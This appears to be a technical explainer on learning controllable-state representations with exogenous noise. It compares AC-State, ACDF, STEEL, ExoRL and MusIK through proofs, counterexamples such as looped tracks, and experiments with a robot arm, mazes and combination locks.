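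So the smallest encoder can still mix in some exogenous information if the noise is perfectly predictable. This doesn't harm planning, because the labels still show exactly what the agent's actions do, but it would matter to someone who read the labels as a list of places.

### What the assumptions exclude

The proof assumes a finite number of endogenous states. Lamb and colleagues point out that this rules out continuous control and makes problems with many combinations impractical, such as controlling an arm with many joints or a robot that handles several objects. Six joints with ten positions each already give a million combinations. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) still describes the guarantee as asymptotic and restricted to finite Ex-BMDPs.

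The bounded diameter means that the agent can always get from any endogenous state to any other, which excludes irreversible events such as a robot breaking or getting permanently stuck. This condition also lets AC-State do without resets, because a single run can visit all of these states as often as training requires. Without it, one mistake may cut the agent off from part of the world for the rest of the run.

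The assumption of deterministic dynamics rules out wheels that slip and doors that other people lock. AC-State can run without this assumption, and Lamb and colleagues note that only part of the proof depends on it. That is the second half, which relies on the exact set of states the agent can reach in a given number of steps.

The data must also come from an endogenous policy that keeps trying every action in every state. Uniformly random actions meet this requirement without any knowledge of the endogenous state. But exploring this way can be very slow, especially where one wrong action undoes many steps of progress.

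Levine and colleagues also identify a problem with relying on a single run. Random actions will eventually take the agent everywhere it can go, but they have no effect on the exogenous state, which may never leave one part of its range. If the parked bicycle is red for the whole run, the agent gets no data about how to label the same places when the bicycle is blue. A neural network may generalise to the blue bicycle anyway, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. They therefore assume enough separate runs to cover such cases.

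They also drop the requirement that the endogenous and exogenous states start out independent, reasoning that if a single run is long enough to learn from, its starting point should not matter.

### A robot arm in front of a television

All three experiments date from 2022 and use small discrete worlds. They are good tests of whether AC-State works as the theory predicts, but they provide no evidence that it scales to the rich, continuous environments in which most robots work.

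In the first experiment, Lamb and colleagues used a real robot arm with six degrees of freedom. They restricted it to nine positions in a three-by-three grid, with the hand at a constant height and virtual walls between some of the cells. The appendix lists five commands (forward, reverse, left, right and stay), although the main text mentions only four. The arm followed random commands for six hours without a reset and produced 14,000 samples, or roughly 300 for each of the 45 combinations of position and command.

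The camera's view also included a television playing a looped video at double speed, flashing lights, a lamp that changed colour, four drinking-bird toys and people moving around. Much of this was correlated from one frame to the next, which is the kind of noise that makes contrastive methods fail. In the last half hour, the experimenters moved or removed some of the distractions. They recalibrated the arm after every 500 movements to keep it from drifting, which also helped keep its dynamics close to deterministic.

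AC-State received only the images from the front camera and the commands. Lamb and colleagues evaluated the result in three ways. They measured how often a probe, the small network described earlier, found the arm's true position. They also compared the learned map of transitions with the true one, averaging the difference over all positions and commands. Finally, they tried to rebuild the camera image from the representation. A large error here generally means that the encoder has discarded the background.

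| Method | Probe finds the true position | Error in the learned transitions | Image reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 20.82% | 82.2% | 50.56 |
| Model that predicts the next image | 21.30% | 76.4% | 65.48 |
| Contrastive learning | 33.05% | 66.1% | 45.20 |
| One-step inverse model | 86.75% | 16.6% | 88.70 |
| AC-State | 99.83% | 0.52% | 88.04 |

Random guessing among nine positions would be right 11% of the time, so the autoencoder's representation contained little information about where the arm was. Its lower reconstruction error shows that it contained a lot of information about the rest of the scene. Images reconstructed from AC-State's representation showed the arm in the right place, with the television and the lights blank.

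The two inverse models had almost the same reconstruction error, and both removed the background, as the theory predicts. The longer gaps helped the model separate the arm's positions better. The autoencoder confused positions that looked similar on camera, whereas the one-step model merged the middle row, as described earlier.

This merger does not make a one-step model less accurate if walls prevent sideways moves within the middle row. "Left", "right" and "stay" then all leave the arm where it is, so no model can use the images before and after to determine which of the three commands was given. Moves to and from the outer rows remain easy to identify because the outer positions keep their own labels.

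The mistake shows up in two-step predictions, as it did in the corridor, provided the arm can move freely along the far row and from there into the middle row.

The three positions probably did not merge completely in practice, because the probe reached 86.75% accuracy. If the three had shared one label and the arm had visited all nine positions equally often, the probe could have been right at most seven times in nine, or 78%.

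Lamb and colleagues report figures for a one-step model only in the robot arm experiment. In the mazes and the house, they compare AC-State with methods that don't predict actions at all, so those two experiments provide no evidence about the value of using more than one step.

### Nine mazes and eight other agents

In the second experiment, each image shows nine mazes side by side, each with its own agent. The agents look and move alike, but AC-State receives the actions of only one. The other eight move at random. If each maze has 68 positions, as in the results for a harder version of the task, the nine agents can be arranged in about 3 × 10^16 ways.

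AC-State recovered the position of the agent whose actions were recorded almost perfectly from 3,000 samples, and ignored the other eight agents. Nothing in the image distinguishes this agent, so it counts as endogenous only because of the recorded actions. Training on another agent's actions would have recovered that agent's position instead. Ignoring the other agents is right here because they can't affect this agent or its task, but some agents that share a space do affect each other.

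Levine and colleagues ran a similar version with 5,000 random steps, using the code that Lamb and colleagues had released. In all 20 training runs, AC-State learned an encoder that the agent could use to plan a whole sequence of actions in advance. This confirmation is useful because it comes from a separate group, particularly one that had found the error in the proof.

Lamb and colleagues then made exploration harder by adding actions that reset the agent to the top-left corner. PPE, by contrast, had relied on resets. According to the main text, a third of the actions are resets, which gives the agent a 1.7% chance of taking ten random steps without one. The appendix describes four movement actions and four reset actions, which would lower that chance to about 0.1%. Either way, random actions rarely take the agent far. After 25,000 samples, random exploration had reached no more than a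 quarter of the positions.

The remedy is to explore with the encoder while it is still learning. The agent counts where each action has led from each learned state and uses these counts as a map. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Choose a goal on the map, with a preference for states it has seldom seen.
2. Take one random action.
3. Follow the shortest known route to the goal.
4. Train the encoder to predict the random action from step 2.

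Unlike the random action, the planned actions can depend on the noise, because they rely on the encoder. An encoder that still confuses noise with position may produce different plans for the same place. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that this can violate the assumption of an endogenous policy. The method still worked in the maze. The agent had visited 27 of the 68 positions after 2,000 samples, 63 after 8,000 and all of them after 18,000, and the final map had no measurable error. In 25,000 samples, it reached only 20 positions with a contrastive encoder or an autoencoder, and 25 with a model that predicts the next image.

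The same experiment shows how far the practical bottleneck is from the ideal one. After 18,000 samples the encoder was using 79 labels for 68 positions, so some positions had more than one. This is mild under-abstraction, and it did no harm to the map. A codebook that was too small did more damage:

| Labels available | Positions explored | Error in the learned transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80.9% | 25.4% |
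| 60 | 97.1% | 8.7% |
| 70 | 98.5% | 4.4% |
| 80 | 100% | 0.0% |

Fifty labels can't separate 68 positions, so the encoders in the first two rows had to merge some of them. Even 70 labels were not quite enough, although an ideal encoder would have needed only 68. It therefore seems safer to provide too many labels than too few.

### A house with a moving camera

The third experiment used Matterport, a simulator built from images of real houses. The agent moves at random between a fixed set of viewpoints and sees a panorama of 12 pictures at each. At some steps, the simulator moves the camera up or down among three elevations. The viewpoint is the endogenous state, and the elevation is the noise. Lamb and colleagues collected 20,000 transitions in a single run.

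The simulator lets an agent choose the elevation, but the elevation counts as noise in this experiment because it changes randomly and the recorded actions leave out those changes. If Lamb and colleagues had included the changes among the actions, the elevation would have been part of the endogenous state and AC-State would have had to keep it.

They measured how well the representation revealed the viewpoint, how well it hid the elevation, and how many labels it used. If E is the percentage of elevations that a predictor gets right from the representation, the score for hiding the elevation is

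1 − (E − 33.33) / (100 − 33.33)

The score is 1 if the representation contains nothing about the camera's elevation, so that the predictor can only guess among three options, and 0 if the predictor can always recover the elevation. AC-State outperformed an autoencoder, a model that predicts the next image and a contrastive method on all three measures. The other methods also captured the viewpoint but failed to discard the elevation.

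The images of the house are far more realistic than those of the mazes, but the prediction task is easier in one respect. The action that AC-State has to predict is the viewpoint to which the agent moves next, so with k = 1 the correct answer is the agent's location in the second image. Even a one-step loss therefore directly trains the encoder to tell all the viewpoints apart, which it would not do if the actions were commands such as "left" and "right". This makes the house a better test of whether action prediction removes noise from realistic images than of whether several steps are needed to keep places distinct.

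## Where predicting actions is not enough: periodic dynamics and the ACDF correction

AC-State separates two states only if merging them would make some first action harder to predict. The original proof assumed that this always happens within D steps, where D is the diameter. Levine and colleagues found environments where it takes many more steps, and others where it never happens. Their corrected algorithm, ACDF, also predicts the next latent state.

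### Witness distance

The witness distance between two states is the smallest number k such that some state can lead to both in exactly k steps. In the five-cell corridor, cells 1 and 4 have witness distance 2. No cell leads to both in one step, but from cell 2 the agent can reach cell 1 by going left twice and cell 4 by going right twice.

Suppose two states have witness distance k, and c is a state that leads to both in k steps. As in the original proof, no first action from c can lead to both, because the state reached by that action would then lead to both in k − 1 steps, and their witness distance would be less than k. An encoder that merges the two states therefore predicts the first action worse.

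AC-State therefore separates any two states whose witness distance is at most K, the longest gap used in training. Lamb and colleagues set K to D, which is enough only if no witness distance exceeds D. Levine and colleagues call this a "flawed implicit assumption" in their conference poster.

### A cart on two loops

The counterexample has four states: a junction, two states on a left loop (L1 and L2), and one on a right loop (R1). At the junction, the agent chooses which loop to enter. In every other state, it moves to the next state along the loop whatever action it takes, until it returns to the junction. The diameter is 3 because the longest of the shortest paths between states, such as the one from L1 through L2 and the junction to R1, take three steps.

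These are the places where the cart can be after leaving the junction:

| Steps from the junction | Possible positions |
|---|---|
| 1 | L1, R1 |
| 2 | L2, junction |
| 3 | L1, R1, junction |
| 4 | L1, L2, R1, junction |

L2 and R1 first appear together after four steps. Starting elsewhere doesn't help, because the cart must then roll to the junction before the agent can influence anything. Their witness distance is therefore 4, one more than the diameter.

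With K = 3, an encoder can give L2 and R1 the same label without any loss of accuracy, because the predictor receives k along with the two labels. If the cart left the junction one or three steps ago, the shared label must mean R1, and if it left two steps ago, it must mean L2. From any other starting point, the labels give no information about the first action, because both actions had the same effect. AC-State selects the smallest encoder that predicts as well as possible, which here has three labels instead of four.

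The mistake shows up at K = 4. If the agent steers at random, the cart is equally likely to be in any of the four positions four steps after leaving the junction. It can be at L2 only if it first went round the right loop, and at R1 only if it first went round the left loop. If L2 and R1 have separate labels, the predictor can identify the first action with certainty. If they share a label, it has to guess in the half of cases where the cart is at L2 or R1, which raises its average loss from 0 to 0.35.

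The merged encoder's error is hard to detect from the transitions between its labels, because they are consistent. From the junction, "left" leads to L1 and "right" leads to the label shared by R1 and L2. L1 also leads to the shared label, which always leads back to the junction. But an agent with a parcel for R1 might deliver it to L2. As Levine and colleagues point out in their slides, the agent can control which of the two places it is in, and the representation doesn't capture this.

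Hiding k from the predictor would also penalize this merger, since R1 would then indicate a first turn to the right and L2 a first turn to the left. But a predictor without the exact k can use a blinking lamp to improve its predictions, as described in the previous section, so this fix would let exogenous noise back into the representation.

### How large K has to be

If the witness distance between two states is finite, Levine and colleagues prove that it is at most 2D² + D. For the cart, D = 3 and the bound is 21, although 4 steps are enough. They also show that the bound cannot be improved much in general, by constructing worlds with arbitrarily large diameters in which AC-State fails even when K is about D²/2.

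The square arises because longer loops require both more laps and longer laps. Suppose a lap of the left loop takes ten steps and a lap of the right loop takes nine, which makes the diameter 17. Two imaginary carts leave the junction together, and one must be at the fourth stop of the right loop when the other is at the ninth stop of the left loop. The cart bound for the ninth stop needs to begin its last lap five steps before the other, but a left lap and a right lap differ by only one step, so this head start takes several laps to build up. The quickest way is for one cart to make four left laps (40 steps) while the other makes five right laps (45 steps). Both reach their stops after 49 steps, so the witness distance is 49.

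In practice, researchers don't know the diameter in advance, so they have to guess K. A very large K is safe in the theory, which assumes unlimited data, but it slows learning. Over long gaps the first action often has little influence on where the agent ends up, and pairs with short, informative gaps make up a smaller share of the training data.

### When no K is enough

If we add a second stop, R2, to the shorter right loop of the original track, both loops take three steps. The cart then returns to the junction every third step, however the agent steers. If it was there at step 0, it will be at L1 or R1 at steps 1, 4 and 7, and at L2 or R2 at steps 2, 5 and 8. The world is periodic, and its phase is the remainder when the step number is divided by 3.

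L1 and L2 belong to different phases, so no starting point can lead to both in the same number of steps. Their witness distance is therefore infinite. The periodic counterexample in the poster by Levine and colleagues also has three phases.

For this track, AC-State needs only three labels: "junction", "left loop" and "right loop". One or two steps after the cart leaves the junction, the loop it is on shows which way the agent steered. After three steps the cart is back at the junction, and from then on its position provides no information about the first turn. Knowing the exact stop never improves the prediction, so the encoder with three labels reaches the lowest possible loss for every K.

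Unlike the merger of L2 and R1, this one produces a map that the agent can't use to predict which label comes next. "Left loop" sometimes leads to "left loop" and sometimes to "junction", so the agent doesn't know when it will next be able to steer. Levine and colleagues reject such an encoder because its labels lack the deterministic dynamics that their setting requires of an endogenous state.

Periodic dynamics can also occur on a grid. On a chessboard, a piece that must move one square up, down, left or right every turn alternates between black and white squares. A wall breaks this alternation if the piece stays on the same square when it bumps into it.

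### Adding a prediction of the next state

Levine and colleagues explain the name ACDF as a sum: AC-State, plus D′, plus a forward model. D′ is any upper bound on the finite witness distances, such as 2D² + D, and it replaces D as the longest gap. The forward model predicts the next label from the current label and the action. For a pair of observations k steps apart, the loss is

−log P(a_t | f(x_t), f(x_{t+k}); k) − log G(f(x_{t+1}) | f(x_t), a_t)

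The first term is AC-State's. In the second, G is the probability the forward model assigns to the label that actually came next. As before, the ideal encoder has the fewest labels among those with the lowest average loss.

On the track with two equal loops, the cart spends two thirds of its time on one loop or the other. With only three labels, the next label during that time is equally likely to be the same loop or the junction, so the forward model's loss is 0.69 at each of those steps, or 0.46 on average over the whole run. ACDF needs all five labels, because with one for each position the next label is always certain and the second term is zero.

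The forward model would be useless on its own, because an encoder that gives everything the same label makes the next label perfectly predictable. *Sensorimotor World Models* demonstrates this collapse with images of a single dot moving on a white background. When the researchers trained the encoder and forward model without predicting actions, the encoder mapped every position of the dot to essentially the same point. In ACDF, predicting actions prevents this collapse, and predicting the next label rules out maps with contradictory arrows.

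Neither term removes the need for long gaps. On the original track, L2 and R1 both lead to the junction, so an encoder that merges them still predicts the next label perfectly. If K is only 3, ACDF makes this mistake just as AC-State does. The forward model does prevent ACDF from merging L1 and L2, which also have witness distance 4 on that track and which AC-State could merge just as easily. Levine and colleagues show that ACDF can still need a K of about D²/4.

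The two terms are enough together once K is at least D′, because states have an infinite witness distance only if they belong to different phases. Predicting actions separates any two states within the same phase, so the phase is the only information about the agent's position that a label can leave out. Zero forward loss means that the current label and the action determine the next label. Everything else, including the phase and the noise, changes independently of the actions. The labels therefore meet the definition of an endogenous state, and the phase can count as exogenous.

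Like AC-State's guarantee, this one assumes unlimited data and gives no bound on how much experience the algorithm needs. Levine and colleagues also note that existing algorithms for Ex-BMDPs assume the agent often visits every endogenous state during training, which becomes unrealistic when states are combinations of many parts.

### More than one correct answer

The theorem guarantees a correct endogenous representation, but there may be several. The previous section's example of two rooms and an alternating lamp has two. It comes from an appendix by Levine and colleagues. One encoder labels only the room, and the other labels each combination of room and lamp state. Both satisfy the definition of an Ex-BMDP and minimize the ACDF loss. More data can't settle which one is right, because every possible run fits both.

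The choice of encoder matters if a person wants the agent to reach a particular room, but not if the goal is only a label. Suppose the agent uses the second encoder. It is in room B with the lamp on (label 2), and someone gives it a picture of room A with the lamp on (label 1) as its goal. The map correctly predicts that staying changes the label from 2 to 1, so the agent stays in room B and the lamp goes off. Room B with the lamp off is also label 1, so the agent registers the goal as reached even though it is in the wrong room.

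Periodic movement can create the same ambiguity without a lamp. Suppose ten rooms form a ring, numbered 0 to 9, and an agent must move one room clockwise or anticlockwise at every step. The room number alternates between even and odd whatever the agent does, so whether it is even can count as exogenous. The endogenous state is then a position on a ring of five labels, in which rooms 2 and 7 share a label. A clockwise step always moves the agent one label forward, so the dynamics are deterministic. The label and "even" or "odd" together identify the room.

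AC-State and ACDF both select this encoder over one with ten labels. It merges rooms that most people would call different. This is defensible because the agent can never choose between room 2 and room 7 at the same step, although it can choose to be in room 2 at one time and in room 7 at another. The phrase "the controllable state" obscures the fact that more than one split is possible. Choosing the encoder with the fewest labels decides between them for the ring, but not for the lamp, where both encoders have two labels.

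### Simulations and mazes

Levine and colleagues first compared the algorithms in small simulated worlds where the encoder is simply a table, so that a failure can't come from a poorly trained network. They ran each setting many times and counted how often the algorithm found a correct encoder. The table gives the smallest K they tried that worked in at least 95% of runs with the most data:

| World | AC-State | ACDF |
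|---|---|---|
| Control, without either problem | 2 | 1 |
| Witness distance above the diameter, smaller example | 7 | 1 |
| Witness distance above the diameter, larger example | 22 | 13 |
| Periodic | none of 1 to 4 | 2 |

AC-State failed in every run in the periodic world, as the theory predicts. With K = 1, ACDF's success rate fell from 30% after 100 steps to 6% after 1,600, so extra data made it settle on a wrong encoder. With K = 2, ACDF succeeded in every run from 200 steps onwards.

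The larger example shows that the forward model can reduce the data needed even where AC-State would eventually succeed. After 4,000 steps, ACDF with K = 16 was right in 96% of runs, while AC-State was right in at most 2% for any K. AC-State reached 98% with K = 22, but only after 16,000 steps.

Choosing K too large also lowered AC-State's success rate. In the same world, with the same 16,000 steps, the rate fell from 98% with K = 22 to 38% with K = 28. In the control world, with only 100 steps of data, it fell from 74% with K = 2 to zero with K = 5.

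The second set of experiments used images and neural networks. Levine and colleagues added ACDF and a periodic maze to the test from the previous section, in which the agent has to plan a whole sequence of actions in advance:

| Maze | AC-State | ACDF |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 of 20 runs | 20 of 20 runs |
| Periodic | 1 of 20 runs | 19 of 20 runs |

A difference of 18 runs out of 20 is too large to be chance, and the forward model did no harm in the baseline maze. Surprisingly, in tests of different settings on the periodic maze, ACDF succeeded only with K = 1 and failed in every run with K = 5 or K = 10. The version that worked was therefore a one-step inverse model with a forward model attached.

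The experiment is good evidence for predicting the next state but no evidence for predicting actions over several steps. The theory doesn't explain the failures at larger K, because a correct encoder can still reach the lowest loss with longer gaps. The failures presumably came from the training, which the proof assumes to be perfect.

Levine and colleagues describe the worlds in which AC-State fails as edge cases. If even one state can lead to itself, every witness distance is at most D, because the agent can wait there before the shorter of two trips so that both take the same number of steps. If the cart could wait at the junction, it could reach L2 in two steps by going left, or R1 in two steps by waiting once and then going right. Being able to wait would also stop the world from being periodic when the loops are equally long.

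Many real systems have such a state, because a robot can usually stand still or push against a wall. Lamb and colleagues' robot arm had a "stay" command, so their experiment couldn't have revealed either problem. The flaws matter more for agents that can never pause. A single state where the agent can stay put may also be little practical help if the agent rarely visits it, since the proof relies on pairs of observations that start there.

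## Learning from one unbroken run and with random dynamics

AC-State and ACDF learn from a single run without restarts, but their guarantees assume unlimited data. PPE has a bound on the data it needs, but its agent must return to the same start after every attempt. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) prove such a bound for a single run in *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory*, published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They describe it as the first such result for general classes of encoder. Their algorithm is STEEL (Single-Trajectory Exploration for Ex-BMDPs via Looping).

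STEEL doesn't predict actions, so it is not an inverse model. Its agent repeats a fixed list of actions. If the endogenous dynamics are deterministic, the agent eventually enters a cycle, because there are only finitely many endogenous states and the same list always has the same result from the same state. The agent then keeps returning to the states in that cycle, so it doesn't need restarts.

### Mapping the corridor with loops

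STEEL keeps a map of the transitions it has found so far. In each round it builds a list of actions that leads off the map from every state on it:

1. Pick a known state and plan the shortest route from it to a transition that is not on the map. Add this route to the list.
2. Work out where the agent would now be if it had started from each of the other known states. Drop the cases in which it has already left the map.
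3. Pick one of the remaining cases and plan again from there, until no cases are left.

The agent then repeats the list until it has settled into a cycle and collected enough images. Since the list always leads off the map, the cycle must contain at least one new transition.

In the five-cell corridor, suppose the agent starts in cell 2 and STEEL's first list is simply "left":

| Round | List of actions | Cells in the cycle | New transitions |
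|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 1 | left from 1 |
| 2 | right | 5 | right from 5 |
| 3 | right, left | 4, 5 | right from 4, left from 5 |
| 4 | left, left, right | 2, 1, 1 | left from 2, right from 1 |
| 5 | right, right, left, left | 2, 3, 4, 3 | right from 2, both from 3, left from 4 |

Before round 3, the map contains only "left" from cell 1 and "right" from cell 5. "Right" leads off the map from cell 1 but leaves the agent in place in cell 5, so the list also needs a "left". If round 4 stops with the agent in cell 2, round 5 completes the map. STEEL needs at most as many rounds as there are transitions, which is ten here.

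### Recognising the same place again

The table labels each cell with a number, but the agent sees only images. It has to work out how long the cycle is and which images show the same place.

Suppose three rooms, A, B and C, form a ring, and the agent keeps moving clockwise. To test whether the cycle has length 3, STEEL puts every third image in one set and the others in a second set. The first set shows only room A and the second shows only B and C, so a classifier that recognises room A separates them perfectly. If STEEL tests length 4, both sets contain images of all three rooms, and a perfect classifier is very unlikely to exist.

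STEEL tests the longest possible cycle first and accepts the first length that passes. It starts with the longest because a length that is too short can also pass. In a ring of four rooms, length 2 puts A and C in one set and B and D in the other, and some classifier may be able to separate the two sets.

Once STEEL has found the cycle's length, it collects a set of images for each position in the cycle. It compares each set with the sets for states already on the map. If no classifier can separate two sets perfectly, STEEL treats them as images of the same state.

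### Why the mixing time matters

Exogenous noise can spoil these comparisons. Suppose a lamp is on all morning and off all afternoon, and the agent photographs cell 1 at both times. A classifier can separate the morning photographs from the afternoon ones by whether the lamp is on, so STEEL would count cell 1 as two places.

STEEL therefore leaves a gap between the images it compares, based on the mixing time of the noise. The mixing time is the number of steps after which the noise depends little on where it started. More exactly, the probability of any event involving the noise must by then be within 1/4 of its long-run value, whatever the starting point.

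An error of 1/4 sounds large, but it is small enough for the proof. Take any classifier, and let p be the long-run probability that it answers "yes" to an image of cell 1. To split cell 1 into two places, it must answer "yes" to every image in one set and "no" to every image in the other. For one image from each set, the probability of this is at most

(p + 1/4) · (1 − p + 1/4) ≤ 9/16

The product is largest when p = 1/2. For n pairs of images, the probability is at most (9/16)^n, and the chance that any classifier in the set F succeeds is at most |F| · (9/16)^n. So the number of pairs needs to grow only with ln |F|. For the largest lock in the experiments below, STEEL's formula requires 54 pairs.

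The noise can have a huge number of states and still mix quickly. The same lock has 472 components that switch on and off at random, giving about 10^142 patterns, but Levine and colleagues show that the noise's mixing time is at most 35 steps.

### The bound on the number of steps

With probability at least 1 − δ, STEEL finds the correct map of the endogenous states and an encoder that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the images of each state. Up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, the number of steps is

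N·D·S²·A·ln(|F|/δ) + S·A·t·ln(N·|F|/δ) + (S²·D/ε)·ln(|F|/δ) + (S·t/ε)·ln(|F|/δ)

S is the number of endogenous states, A the number of actions and D the diameter. N is an upper bound on S and t is an upper bound on the mixing time; STEEL needs both in advance. F is the set of classifiers, which must contain, for each endogenous state, one that recognises it perfectly.

The first two terms are the number of steps needed for the map. There are at most SA rounds, and a list of actions has at most S(D + 1) entries. Testing cycle lengths up to N takes on the order of N·S·D + t steps for each image pair. Multiplying this by the number of rounds and the required number of pairs gives the two terms.

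The last two terms come from learning the encoder. Once the map is complete, the agent visits all the states repeatedly to collect more images, and STEEL trains one classifier per state. An agent that starts its task immediately after mapping can skip this stage, which removes the two terms with ε. Its current state is already known, and the map gives the result of each action, so it can track its state without further images.

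The largest power of S appears in a term without t because the agent keeps moving while the noise changes. A long loop passes through many states, so the agent can collect observations from all of them during the same waiting period.

### Two conditions that no algorithm can avoid

Levine and colleagues argue that any algorithm that learns from a single run needs some information about how quickly the noise changes. Suppose a lamp stays on for the whole run, and the agent learns what every cell looks like in its light. A second world could be identical except that the cells' appearances are swapped when the lamp is off. The run fits both worlds equally well, but no single encoder is right in the dark in both. Without information about the noise, the algorithm can't determine whether to keep running until the lamp changes. The same example shows that in the worst case the number of steps must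 grow at least in proportion to the mixing time.

The agent must also be able to get from any endogenous state to any other. Suppose a room has a one-way exit, and the agent doesn't know which action leads through it. The first action it tries might be the one that leads out, and then it can never try the others in that room.

STEEL also requires the noise to be aperiodic, which excludes a lamp that alternates at every step. This resolves the ambiguity in the previous section's ring of ten rooms, where AC-State and ACDF could give rooms 2 and 7 the same label by treating "even or odd" as exogenous. STEEL's guarantee requires ten labels, because "even or odd" alternates forever and so doesn't meet its requirement for noise.

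### Locks, mazes and a difficult track

Levine and colleagues tested STEEL on a combination lock and on the nine mazes that Lamb and colleagues had used for AC-State. A wrong action on this lock sends the agent back to the first state instead of into a dead branch, which would violate the reachability condition. They ran each environment 20 times with everything except the noise held fixed, and 20 times with varied settings:

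| Environment | Endogenous states | Steps, fixed settings | Average steps, varied settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | 20 | 1.89 million | 2.00 million |
| Lock | 30 | 4.29 million | 4.78 million |
| Lock | 40 | 7.91 million | 9.59 million |
| Nine mazes | 68 | 41.0 million | 41.3 million |

STEEL found the correct map and encoder in all 160 runs. With fixed settings, all 20 runs of an environment took the same number of steps. The theory predicts this, since the noise should not influence any of the agent's choices unless the algorithm fails.

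On the longest lock, random actions would get from the first state to the last with a probability of only about 10⁻¹². So STEEL explores well, but the test is weak evidence that it can interpret images, because each classifier uses a single component of the observation and each endogenous state has one component that reveals it. STEEL also received fairly tight limits on the mixing time. For the mazes, it was given 300 steps, close to the calculated limit of 293, which nobody would know in practice.

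AC-State and ACDF needed only about 1,000 to 10,000 steps in the mazes. Levine and colleagues attribute the difference partly to STEEL's sample sizes, which must be large enough for the worst case. The neural network used for AC-State and ACDF also had a built-in tendency to focus on one maze.

STEEL did better on a track designed to be hard for multistep inverse models. The track has two loops with q stops each, and the agent can steer at only one stop per loop. If it stays on its loop, it returns to that stop after q steps. If it switches, it reaches the other loop's steering stop after p steps. When p = 41 and q = 43, AC-State can tell the loops apart only if its longest gap K exceeds 1,722 steps. The next table shows how many steps each method took before every test run gave a correct encoder:

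| p and q | Endogenous states | STEEL | AC-State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 10 | 59,700 | 4,000 |
| 11 and 13 | 26 | 907,000 | 1 million |
| 29 and 31 | 62 | 11 million | 100 million |
| 41 and 43 | 86 | 28.3 million | 500 million |

Levine and colleagues gave AC-State considerable help in this comparison. It only had to choose between the correct encoder and one that merges the loops, and they tuned K separately for each track. They also used the true map to steer its agent towards rarely visited states, but this didn't reduce the amount of data AC-State needed. Random actions already covered the track well, and the most visited state got only about twice as many visits as the least visited one.

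The track has no exogenous noise, and few real environments are likely to resemble it, but the comparison shows that AC-State can need far more data than its results in the mazes suggest.

STEEL's main practical weakness is that it needs strictly deterministic endogenous dynamics. PPE can tolerate a rare unexpected transition because the next restart returns the agent to a known state. In STEEL, one such transition can shift the agent's position in its loop, so that later images end up in the wrong sets. Levine and colleagues say that fixing this may require significant changes. STEEL also needs a training procedure that finds a perfect classifier whenever one exists, which is feasible for linear classifiers but not for anything much more complicated.

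### Allowing random dynamics

Robots that slip need an algorithm that allows actions to have random results. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (Efroni, Foster and colleagues, 2022) provides one, ExoRL, which also allows random starting states. But ExoRL requires each observation to be a list of d separate variables, of which the agent can influence at most k. A camera image doesn't come in this form, since no single pixel gives the robot's position.

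Randomness makes it hard to establish that a variable is exogenous, because an action may change the variable's probabilities too little to detect, or only in a state that takes careful planning to reach. ExoRL therefore searches for the smallest set of variables that a policy can use to reach every endogenous state about as reliably as possible, rather than trying to classify every variable. Exogenous variables don't help with this, so the smallest set excludes them. With limited data, a useless variable can appear to help slightly, so ExoRL adds a penalty for each variable it includes. The resulting policies are endogenous, which keeps s and e independent in the data for the next round.

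To find a policy within ε of the best possible reward, ExoRL needs a number of episodes of order

A·S³·H²·(S + H²)·k³·ln(d·m·A·H/δ)·(1/ε² + 1/η²)

where m is the number of values each variable can take and S = m^k is the number of endogenous states. H is the length of an episode. The agent must be able to reach every endogenous state with probability at least η at each step, except for states it can't reach at that step at all.

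Irrelevant variables add very little to this bound, because d appears only inside the logarithm. Computing time is a bigger problem, since ExoRL checks every set of up to k variables. For k = 3, that is about 167,000 sets when d = 100 and 167 million when d = 1,000. Efroni and colleagues leave open whether a faster method exists.

*Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) allows both images and random dynamics. Its algorithm, MusIK, learns a multistep inverse model, as AC-State does. Unlike HOMER, it doesn't need a minimum probability of reaching each state. But its guarantee is for block MDPs, which have no separate exogenous state. Levine and colleagues point out that any noise correlated over time therefore has to be part of the latent state.

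This makes MusIK's sample bound grow very quickly with such noise. The bound is of order A²H⁴S¹⁰(AS³ + ln |Φ|)/ε², where Φ is the set of possible encoders. Ten blinking lamps would multiply S by 1,024 and the term with S¹³ by about 10³⁹. MusIK might still ignore the lamps in practice, since they don't help to predict actions, but this isn't guaranteed.

*The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* handles random dynamics and exogenous noise together, but its method needs the local simulator described earlier. Levine and colleagues call this a considerably stronger requirement than PPE's restarts. The agent has to restore the whole scene, including the exogenous noise.

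| Method | Access to the environment | Endogenous dynamics | Correlated exogenous noise | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE | restarts from one state | nearly deterministic | allowed | finite-sample |
| AC-State, ACDF | one run | deterministic | allowed | in the limit |
| STEEL | one run | deterministic | allowed if it mixes within a known time | finite-sample |
| ExoRL | restarts from random states, variables already separate | random | allowed | finite-sample |
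| MusIK | restarts from random states | random | only as part of the latent state | finite-sample |
| *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* | return to any earlier observation | random | allowed | finite-sample |

### When one image is not enough

All these methods assume that the current observation is enough to identify the endogenous state. This can fail when, for example, a bend hides part of the sidewalk. *Generalizing Multi-Step Inverse Models for Representation Learning to Finite-Memory POMDPs* (2024) makes the weaker assumption that the observations within a known window of time are enough. According to Levine and colleagues, the paper gives no bound on how much data its method needs.

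STEEL relaxes the block assumption in a more limited way. Each image must still identify the endogenous state, but it doesn't have to identify the exogenous state. For example, if the agent switches off a television, the programme continues unseen, so the image no longer shows the whole exogenous state. Earlier definitions of the Ex-BMDP exclude this case.

### Combinations of many objects

The bounds for PPE, STEEL, ExoRL and MusIK all grow polynomially with the number of endogenous states. Levine and colleagues call the assumption that this number is finite and small "a major limitation". The assumption fails when a robot has to handle several objects, because every combination of their positions is a separate state.

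Suppose a robot hand has 20 possible positions, and each object on the table can be in ten places. To train its encoder, STEEL needs (3S/ε)·ln(16S²|F|/δ) images of each state. The table uses the settings from the lock experiments (512 classifiers, with ε and δ both 0.05) and assumes that the robot takes ten steps per second:

| Objects | Endogenous states | Minimum time to collect the images |
|---|---|---|
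| 0 | 20 | 12 hours |
| 1 | 200 | 63 days |
| 2 | 2,000 | 21 years |
| 3 | 20,000 | 2,400 years |

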